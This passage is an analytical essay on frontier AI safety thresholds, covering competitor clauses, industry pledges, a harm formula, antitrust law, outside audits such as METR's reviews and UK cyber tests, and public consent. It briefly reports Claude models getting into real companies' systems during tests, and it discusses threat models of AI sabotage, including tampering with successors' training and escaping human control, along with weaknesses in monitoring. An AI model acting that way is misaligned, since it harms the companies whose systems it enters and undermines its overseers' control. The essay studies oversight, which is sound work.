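OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction, letting the company lower its requirements after a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, so the level of protection required depends on the rival's safeguards. To use invented figures, if OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 70%, this condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 71%. OpenAI would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully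 raise the overall risk, which would be easier to argue once the rival's model was available.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes no comparable clause from Google DeepMind among its examples. It does quote the company's statement that its framework will reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". That statement is about what would make the framework effective, and it doesn't oblige Google DeepMind to delay a release, whatever its rivals do.

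### How a company could check on its rivals

Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether one of its scenarios applies and will have to use its best judgment. A company can fairly easily learn some things about a rival, though. It can buy access to the rival's released model and try to break its safeguards, and it can read the rival's safety framework and published test results.

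A company can do little to check how well a rival guards its model weights, because a detailed public account of the defences would help thieves. Unreleased models are even harder to check, because a rival holding back a finished model looks, from outside, much like one that hasn't finished it. Yet Anthropic's first two commitments both depend on what competitors will "soon" develop, so it would need to know about models that their makers have good commercial reasons to hide.

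The companies also have reasons to mislead each other. Under Anthropic's second commitment, competitors could slow Anthropic down by exaggerating their own safeguards. Anthropic would judge their evidence itself, and would be free to proceed if it decided the evidence was weak. OpenAI would likewise judge for itself whether a rival had been careless, and would gain from finding that the rival had.

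Anthropic has accepted a partial remedy. If its case for going ahead relies partly on marginal risk when industry-wide risk is high, it must explain in its Risk Report what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and how that affected its assessment. Competitors could then dispute the account in public. But the report may come out after the decision, because Anthropic publishes one only every three to six months, with separate updates for some models. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

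### What the companies have promised together

Three collective pledges might have given developers more confidence in one another. None of them contains a common threshold or a penalty.

| Pledge | Thresholds | Checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each company sets its own | Each company publishes its approach | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | None |
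| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | None |

The Seoul commitments come closest to a shared rule. Anterola and colleagues quote the clause that asks companies to "set out thresholds at which severe risks" would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* counts 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It also quotes Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, as saying that in extreme cases the companies had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

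Taken at face value, the Seoul text is a mutual promise to hold back. Anthropic and the other leading developers signed it, yet in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment because it feared that rivals would keep developing. It plainly did not treat its rivals' signatures as good evidence that they would stop, though it could reply that the text lets each company decide which risks are intolerable.

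The White House accord has fewer signatories and sets out more procedures. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it with Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator are to check that these controls work and report to an independent board committee.

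The accord sets no capability level at which a company must act. A company could monitor a model carefully, find that it was extremely dangerous, have its auditor confirm that the monitoring worked, and release the model without breaching the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it allows that codifying the steps into law may eventually make sense.

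Trump called the accord "morally binding". Gilbert could agree, since signing together would normally give each company standing to rebuke the others for a breach. But they would have little to rebuke each other for beyond failing to hire an auditor or set up a committee. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

The original text had no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to some with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Companies can at least see whether a rival has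 hired an auditor by the December deadline, which makes this promise easier to check than most. But the standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different sets, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Six weeks after the accord, another group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a Turkish news report, lists the leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives as the reason that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

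The Call includes a promise of mechanisms for shutting models down. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the French safety organisation CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. Google and Meta did not sign it, and neither did the US or Chinese governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Call and the White House accord, so whichever pledge they rely on, some of their major rivals have not signed it.

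### Deriving a common minimum

Developers could hardly adopt the same threshold today, because they have written different ones. For cyber capability, Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's only threshold describe roughly the same harm. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, and OpenAI's Critical threshold has no equivalent at either other company. Even the two similar thresholds can classify the same model differently, because OpenAI's depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it would add. A model could therefore be High at OpenAI and below the threshold at Google DeepMind.

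The paper proposes a common floor, which any company could exceed, and a shared way of measuring it. For misuse, the common unit is expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The authors calculate this with and without the AI model, take the difference, and add up the differences for all types of attack. They then multiply the result by a number for the conditions of release. It is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers, less than 1 if only vetted customers can, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights.

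Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 10,000 ransomware attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a new model helps them make 15,000 attempts and succeed in 3%, the expected harm rises to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. Multiplying that by a release number of 0.1 for vetted customers gives $25 million of added harm, while a release number of 5 for open weights gives $1.25 billion. A limit of $1 billion a year would therefore allow the company to sell vetted customers access to the model but not to publish its weights, whereas a threshold based only on capability would treat both releases alike.

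The chance that an attack succeeds, P, is the product of the chances of completing each step. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, about 3% of attempts succeed. If a model raised each chance to 60%, about 8% would succeed, so modest help at every step can more than double the harm.

The method works better for cyber risk than for biology because cybercrime is so common. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It treats the $16.6 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, in 859,532 complaints, as a lower bound. For capability, testers can measure how far AI agents get through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Biology has no comparable record. The paper applies the same method there and concludes that the evidence is too thin for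 a numerical floor, so it uses the method only to identify what evidence is missing.

To use more invented figures, one analyst might expect one serious attempt at a biological attack every ten years, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and 10,000 deaths if it succeeded. That makes one expected death a year. Another might expect an attempt every year, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success and ten million deaths if it succeeded, which makes 100,000 expected deaths a year. With so few past attacks to learn from, neither could easily show that the other was wrong.

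Even the cyber calculation depends heavily on guesswork, as the authors acknowledge. The total cost of cybercrime comes from outside research, but the authors assumed the attack volumes, the success rates, the division of harm among types of attack and the release numbers, which they offer as illustrations. They consider the evidence weakest on how much the conditions of release matter, and the release number decided the result in the ransomware example. A company that set it at 3 instead of 5 could publish the weights and claim to have respected the common limit.

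Crime statistics wouldn't settle the matter afterwards either. The paper's benchmark is the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53, although the statute applies that figure to a single incident, not a yearly total. An extra $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion, too little to detect in an estimate that might be wrong by hundreds of billions. The formula is still much more useful than a phrase like "reasonably hardened", because two companies that disagree would have to say which number they disagree about.

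For automated AI research, the paper uses a break in the pace of AI progress, rather than expected harm, as its criterion. This involves measuring progress, establishing the earlier trend, and checking whether a new model departs from it. According to the paper, a floor of this kind already covers the language of all three companies, which makes it the easiest of the three floors for rivals to share.

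### Is an agreement to wait legal?

Competition law may prevent companies from giving each other the assurance they need. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree not to sell a finished product are limiting supply, as a cartel does. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on this theory. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers treat the leaders' public support for slower development as an illegal agreement.

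The claim looks difficult to prove if the main evidence is public statements. Companies may independently reach the same decision, and the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that competitors may jointly ask the government for laws that suit them. An executive can probably call for a government-led slowdown safely, but would take a legal risk by privately promising a rival to delay a launch until March.

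Good intentions might not protect rival companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The White House's approval might not protect companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court did not grant oil companies immunity just because federal officials had known of their scheme and gone along with it. Eleven days after the subscribers sued, all four defendants signed an accord to meet regularly and set safety standards.

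Agreeing on a test is legally much safer than agreeing on a launch date. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against its effect on competition, and developers could all use the same threshold while each decided separately what to release. But the companies in the example need assurance about each other's launch decisions. If an agreement to hold back carried an expected legal cost of more than 1, mutual restraint would be worth less than 3 to each company, and even the milder game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

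According to the Associated Press, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to adopt a common test, but a joint promise to withhold finished models for a year would need stronger protection from antitrust law.

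The experts have reason to be wary of an exemption, because companies that write a standard together can use it against competitors. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a standards meeting with their own recruits to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code, and the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. AI developers that sell access to their models could similarly set the release number in the harm formula too high for open weights. Their open-weight competitors would then cross the common limit sooner, and nobody yet has the data to show that the number is too high.

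## Can outside auditors give a threshold force?

Developers can't easily tell whether their rivals are keeping to a threshold, but they might all let the same auditor inspect their records. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI tried something close to this when they took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside those companies could get out of control. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

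An auditor with that kind of access could announce that a model was above its developer's threshold. The announcement would be very useful to rivals deciding whether to hold back, but it wouldn't delay the release unless someone acted on it.

### What an auditor can check

Suppose Heron's developer invites an auditor a month before the launch. The auditor's easiest task is to confirm that the company followed its own procedures, for example that the testers finished before the decision and that the advisory group saw their results. Anthropic promises a yearly outside review of this kind, which its policy limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Because such a review doesn't assess the threshold itself, a company could pass every time even if its threshold were hopeless.

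The auditor could also repeat the tests. Heron's 57 was close enough to the threshold that a second team might well get a result above it, if the company gave that team enough time and the same version of the model its own testers used.

Judging whether the safeguards suffice is harder, because the auditor must estimate who will attack them and with how much effort. But an outsider who kept attacking them might catch what the company misses. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document of that name, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had a gap for eleven months before it noticed. Checking procedures would probably not have revealed the gap.

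Finally, the auditor could ask whether the threshold is in the right place. This question is partly technical. In May 2026, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's case on automated research overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it. But an auditor has no special expertise in how many deaths are worth risking for a better model, and no more right than the developer to decide.

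### What has to follow from a finding

Suppose the auditor concludes that Heron's safeguards are not good enough. If the finding is confidential, the company can still release the model the next day. If the auditor publishes the finding, staff may protest and some customers may leave, but the company can still go ahead if it thinks it can bear the criticism.

Contracts and insurance can make it costly to release a model after an unfavourable audit opinion. Releasing Heron three months early might earn the developer $60 million (all figures here are invented). If the hospitals' contracts let them withhold $25 million after an unfavourable opinion, the early release still gains $35 million. If the developer's insurer also refuses to provide cover worth $50 million to the company, the early release loses $15 million and the company waits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier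 AI Auditing*, want governments to add similar pressure as customers by writing audits and explicit insurance cover for AI risks into their purchasing rules.

A law could go further and forbid release without a favourable opinion from the auditor. The auditor could then veto a release, so choosing the auditor would matter almost as much as choosing the threshold.

### METR's review of October 2026

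Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. It had raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". This is the danger that an AI system with access to sensitive assets will carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely, for instance by tampering with the training of its successors. METR published a review of the report's section on this danger on 20 October.

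*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes the work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers see only the reviews that a company has allowed.

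Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was low. It based this on eight claims, including that its models probably lacked strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put much less weight on safeguards and alignment training.

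Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An approval based on the models' present limits may be correct, but it expires as the models improve. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the review under a heading that says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that risk was low, and a hurried reader might remember only the second half. A rule requiring a favourable opinion would have to specify what the opinion was about. Anthropic would have passed if METR had to agree that the risk was low, and would probably have failed if METR had to find the argument adequate.

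No available account records a change by Anthropic in response to the October review. Anthropic announced much wider access for METR five days before the review came out, but linked this to a September promise and the White House accord. Earlier reviews had clearer effects. In March METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the company to bring the public text into line with the later one. In May METR found, among larger faults, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR then wrote a second version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to allow for corrections it expected, and still thought the evidence did not support the conclusion. These corrections were to documents, and Opus 4.6 was already on sale.

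| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR used | Verdict on risk | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, up to Opus 4.6 | The report and some non-public material | Agreed it was very low | Evidence in the report inadequate |
| October | Misalignment, models up to July | The internal report only | Agreed it was low | Report far from ruling out misalignment |
| November | Automated research, models up to July | A private report and extensive internal data | Agreed it was low | Models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

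The May verdict also shows a problem with requiring an opinion before release. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the launch, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A reviewer who had to give an opinion before launch would have had less evidence.

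Preparing for an outside audit can lead a company to find what it had missed, before the auditor reads anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic had found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while putting together transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth case.

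### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Anthropic has undergone METR's reviews largely voluntarily so far. Its policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report both covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research and is "significantly redacted" in its public version. That means readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. The Trust can also ask for a review in other cases, though the result may stay private.

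The duty to consult an outsider depends on Anthropic's own reading of its threshold, which an outsider might dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but that opinion doesn't trigger the duty. Anthropic's November statement to investors may not trigger it either, because the duty requires a conclusion about a particular model and the statement relied on expected future models.

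Anthropic picks the reviewers, but it must consult the board and get the Trust's approval. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't be relatives, partners or housemates of its staff. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, which excludes teams whose revenue depends entirely on companies like Anthropic. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

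The timetable weakens the outside review. The reviewer may receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already decided. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment, so a model could be on sale for 37 days before anyone outside Anthropic gives an opinion. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later, but the two executives would still have decided first.

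Anthropic comes closest to giving a reason for keeping the decision when it points to the lack of established reviewers, which is why it calls external review "an experiment". It hopes the public and its employees will take the reviewers' judgments seriously. Keeping the decision is partly sensible, because an untested reviewer with a veto could block a safe model by mistake, and nobody could hear an appeal. But Anthropic could promise to wait for the reviewer's opinion without promising to follow it, which would delay a release by about five weeks.

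### The UK institute's tests of Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI neither owns nor hires, provided a good example of an outsider checking a capability rating with its own test when it tested two Astra models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that experts spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. They designed it with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, and hardened it according to good practice. They did not deliberately include a way in, so a model had to find one.

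GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs it completed. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so on all 12, once in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50 of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would get 12 out of 12 in about one set of twelve attempts in twenty. But the conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the testers had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions on public sale.

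The institute believes the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures strengthen the case, because OpenAI had rated that model only High, and the test separated the two levels. But Zero Energy is one simulated network, and OpenAI's definition refers to many real systems, so the tests make the rating more credible without showing that the models meet every part of the definition.

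The results came out on 1 December, about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and about two weeks after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so they could not have influenced either decision. They also could not have raised a rating that was already at the top of the scale. The September release had depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, and the results could not help answer that because the safeguards were off during testing.

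OpenAI could still use outside auditors' results to decide how quickly to widen access to the models' advanced hacking skills. A developer that rates its next model below Critical can expect to be asked how that model performs on Zero Energy. Defenders can use the results too. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

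### Levels of assurance and licensed verifiers

An auditor who has "reviewed" a model may have spent a day with a summary or six months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. At level 1, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess particular systems. At level 2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at risks across the whole company. Level 3 is more thorough, and at level 4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

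The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. METR's October review, which depended on a document Anthropic wrote, seems to belong near the bottom of the scale, and its November assessment somewhat higher. The paper also calls for findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them fail. Under that rule, METR's judgment that the risk was low because capabilities were limited would not apply to a much stronger model.

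These levels measure how credible an audit is, not how much power it has over a release. Even if a level 4 audit proved that Heron's safeguards were useless, the developer might still be free to release it. A level 1 audit could stop the release if enough money depended on the result.

California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have received some protection in court if the models injured people or damaged property, so an auditor's finding would have had financial consequences. The bill did not pass that year. Certification would have been voluntary, so a developer would have weighed the protection against the cost of earning it. If a certificate removed a 1% chance of a $2 billion judgment, it would be worth about $20 million, and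 a developer would forgo it if earning it meant a delay that cost $300 million.

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had proposed a compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments would set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, and every developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. These regulators could hire experts and change their methods faster than a ministry can.

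Both schemes could tempt verifiers to win customers by being lenient. The state could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but detecting the leniency would take some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary for the state. Under SB 813, people hurt by a badly certified model would also have found it harder to sue. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw accreditation and would work to government-approved standards. Something like that seems necessary before a certificate excuses anyone from liability.

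### Can the auditor afford to say no?

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to upset them. METR declines cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it still isn't independent. METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which could be worth millions of dollars. Some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges traces part of its funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but concedes that the purpose of one large grant can't be proved.

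Some of this is guilt by association. An auditor that wanted only to please Anthropic would hardly have said publicly, twice in six months, that the company's evidence was inadequate. Still, METR accepted the main conclusion in all three reviews in the table, so nobody has seen what Anthropic would do after an unfavourable one. Gyges also notes that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't remove its government supervisor. That objection would hold even if nobody at METR knew anyone at Anthropic.

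Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from a developer. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for other ways of paying auditors, such as a levy on all developers, with a third party assigning the auditors.

Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people can monitor a company of thousands. After the fourth hacking incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and the first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Six people each reading one transcript a minute would need almost 13 years of full-time work. Anthropic used Claude to read them instead, and an outside auditor would also have to rely on AI, possibly on the model under investigation.

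### Seeing more and publishing less

Access has improved since the October review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team and also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still insist on removing some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

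Anthropic soon used that power. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a great deal of internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR saw far more in November than it had in October, when Anthropic cut nothing, but readers had to take more on trust.

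Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would work against making AI safer. But the evidence allowed several interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were quite unsure how to read it. Another expert might have read it differently, but no outside expert will get the chance.

### Auditing without a standard

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies' claims on the subject are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. Accountants can check a company's accounts because their profession has agreed what counts as revenue. Without a similar standard for AI, an auditor who certified that a model was "sufficiently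 aligned" would be giving a personal opinion.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors hold a company to its own published policy, as well as to existing law and good industry practice. This works well for procedures but less well for a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because the auditor would have to invent the standard while applying it.

The objection is also weaker for some dangers than for others. The UK institute did not need a theory of alignment to find out whether Astra could break into a network. Developers and auditors could agree on a set of hardened networks and a pass mark for cyber capability within months, if they wanted to. If they agreed on a number for loss of control, nobody would understand what it meant.

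Cotra proposes that evaluators act more like scientists for now, testing hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's best safeguards, and outsiders could distinguish good evaluators from those that favor the companies. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain much less from rapid AI development, could help write the standards, but they would need to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed in November.

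## Does the public have to accept the threshold?

The people who might die in an attack have a stronger claim than auditors or scientists to help decide where a threshold should be.

Suppose Heron's developer raises its threshold from 60 hacking exercises to 70 to start selling three months earlier, and this raises the annual chance of a deadly attack on a town's water supply from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000 (the figures are invented). The company gains sales by putting the town at greater risk. The argument for requiring public acceptance is that nobody may impose such a risk on other people without giving them a say, and that a developer does so whenever it chooses a threshold alone.

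This argument concerns the threshold's legitimacy, which is separate from whether anyone obeys or enforces it.

### Rules that everyone could accept

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the requirement its best-known form. In *Communicative Ethics* (1998), he holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it concerns could accept it in a "practical discourse", a discussion in which people try to convince one another with reasons. For moral norms, he adds that everyone concerned must be able to accept, jointly and without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if people generally followed the norm.

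The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists some of the rules for such a discussion. Anyone who can speak and act may join in, question any claim and express their wishes and needs, and nobody may use force to stop them. Under these rules, the townspeople could ask why the mark is 70 and not 40, and the developer would have to answer them.

The residents would also have to be convinced, rather than paid, to accept the threshold. If the developer paid the town $10 million to put up with the extra risk, Habermas would call the result a contract, because each side would have agreed for its own advantage. An agreement in his sense requires the residents to think that 70 is a reasonable threshold for everyone, including towns that received nothing.

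No developer can hold this discussion with everyone a cyberattack might harm, some of whom have not been born yet. The encyclopedia points out that Habermas must therefore let participants speak for people who are absent, and that in the extreme case two people could speak for everyone. Their discussion would then hardly differ from one person imagining what others think, which Habermas regarded as inadequate. A developer could consult only its own ethics staff and claim that everyone would have agreed.

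Habermas has a separate, more practical test for laws. A statute is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it in a legislative process established by law. Legislators may compromise as well as persuade. A company's board is not a legislature, so a threshold that only the board has approved can't pass this test.

### Who counts as affected?

The all-affected principle, a related idea in democratic theory, gives everyone affected by a decision a say in it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces its appeal to the intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Without a say, they are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control.

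The principle is too broad as it stands. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, repeats the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a person choosing whom to marry. The rejected suitors may be deeply affected, but they don't get a vote, and neither do the candidates for a university job. Valentini thinks the principle works better, though still imperfectly, as a duty to take affected people's interests into account.

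The example of the suitors gives Heron's developer little support, because the suitors lose something they never had a right to, while the townspeople could lose their lives. Defenders of the principle usually say that it is limited by people's rights, and here the people outside the company have the strongest rights.

It is harder to say which outsiders count. Angell and Huseby (2020) ask in *The All Affected Principle* whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect a person's interests. Nobody knows before the release which town an attacker will choose, so a rule that included only the people actually affected would identify them too late. A rule that included everyone possibly affected would cover almost anyone who drinks tap water. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that the only coherent reading is an expansive one, which it credits to the political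 theorist Robert Goodin. It also argues that the principle, read this way, can't serve its original purpose of defining who belongs in a democratic group.

*Why the all-affected principle is groundless* goes further and rejects five possible reasons, including self-government and fairness, why being affected should give someone a right to take part. Even if that is correct, Valentini's weaker duty remains. That duty supports consulting the public, because a developer that never asks people about their interests is unlikely to weigh them well, but it doesn't give the public a veto.

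### A veto for everyone

Doctors need a patient's consent before they operate. Requiring actual consent before anyone imposes a risk would give every member of society a veto, as the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains. If each resident of a town of 50,000 independently had a 99.99% chance of agreeing, the chance that nobody would object would be 0.9999 to the power of 50,000, or less than 1%. Nobody could drive to work under such a rule, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk.

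In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. He proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition because the pedestrians it endangers also ride in cars and ambulances, and drivers must be licensed and insured and obey speed limits.

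Heron might meet it too. The residents would get something in return for the risk if the town's water company used Heron to find and repair its own security flaws, but almost nothing if the developer sold Heron only to advertising agencies abroad. Either way, the developer is a poor judge of whether the exchange is fair.

A fair procedure could settle that question without unanimous consent. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, and the plant never opened. Almost half the voters lost, but they had an equal vote and could argue their case beforehand. The vote seems free enough of coercion to count as giving the public a say. But a majority can also vote to put a dangerous plant beside somebody else's village, so a fair procedure needs some protection for the people who would bear most of the risk.

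### What a developer could claim for its framework

To show that the public accepts its safety framework, a developer could appeal to actual consent, hypothetical consent, representation or the absence of protest.

Customers who accept Heron's terms of use give some actual consent. They may have agreed to risks to themselves, as far as they understood them, but they can't agree on behalf of the town.

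The public would be represented in the choice of a threshold only if an elected body had considered the level of risk. A legislature that only requires companies to publish a framework lets each company choose that level itself.

Silence is the weakest basis for claiming that the public has accepted a threshold. David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. People also can't object to a threshold they don't know about. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report* (2026), based on an online survey of 2,010 Australians, found that only 9% had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or National AI Plan. A company's indicative threshold for hacking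 exercises is unlikely to be better known.

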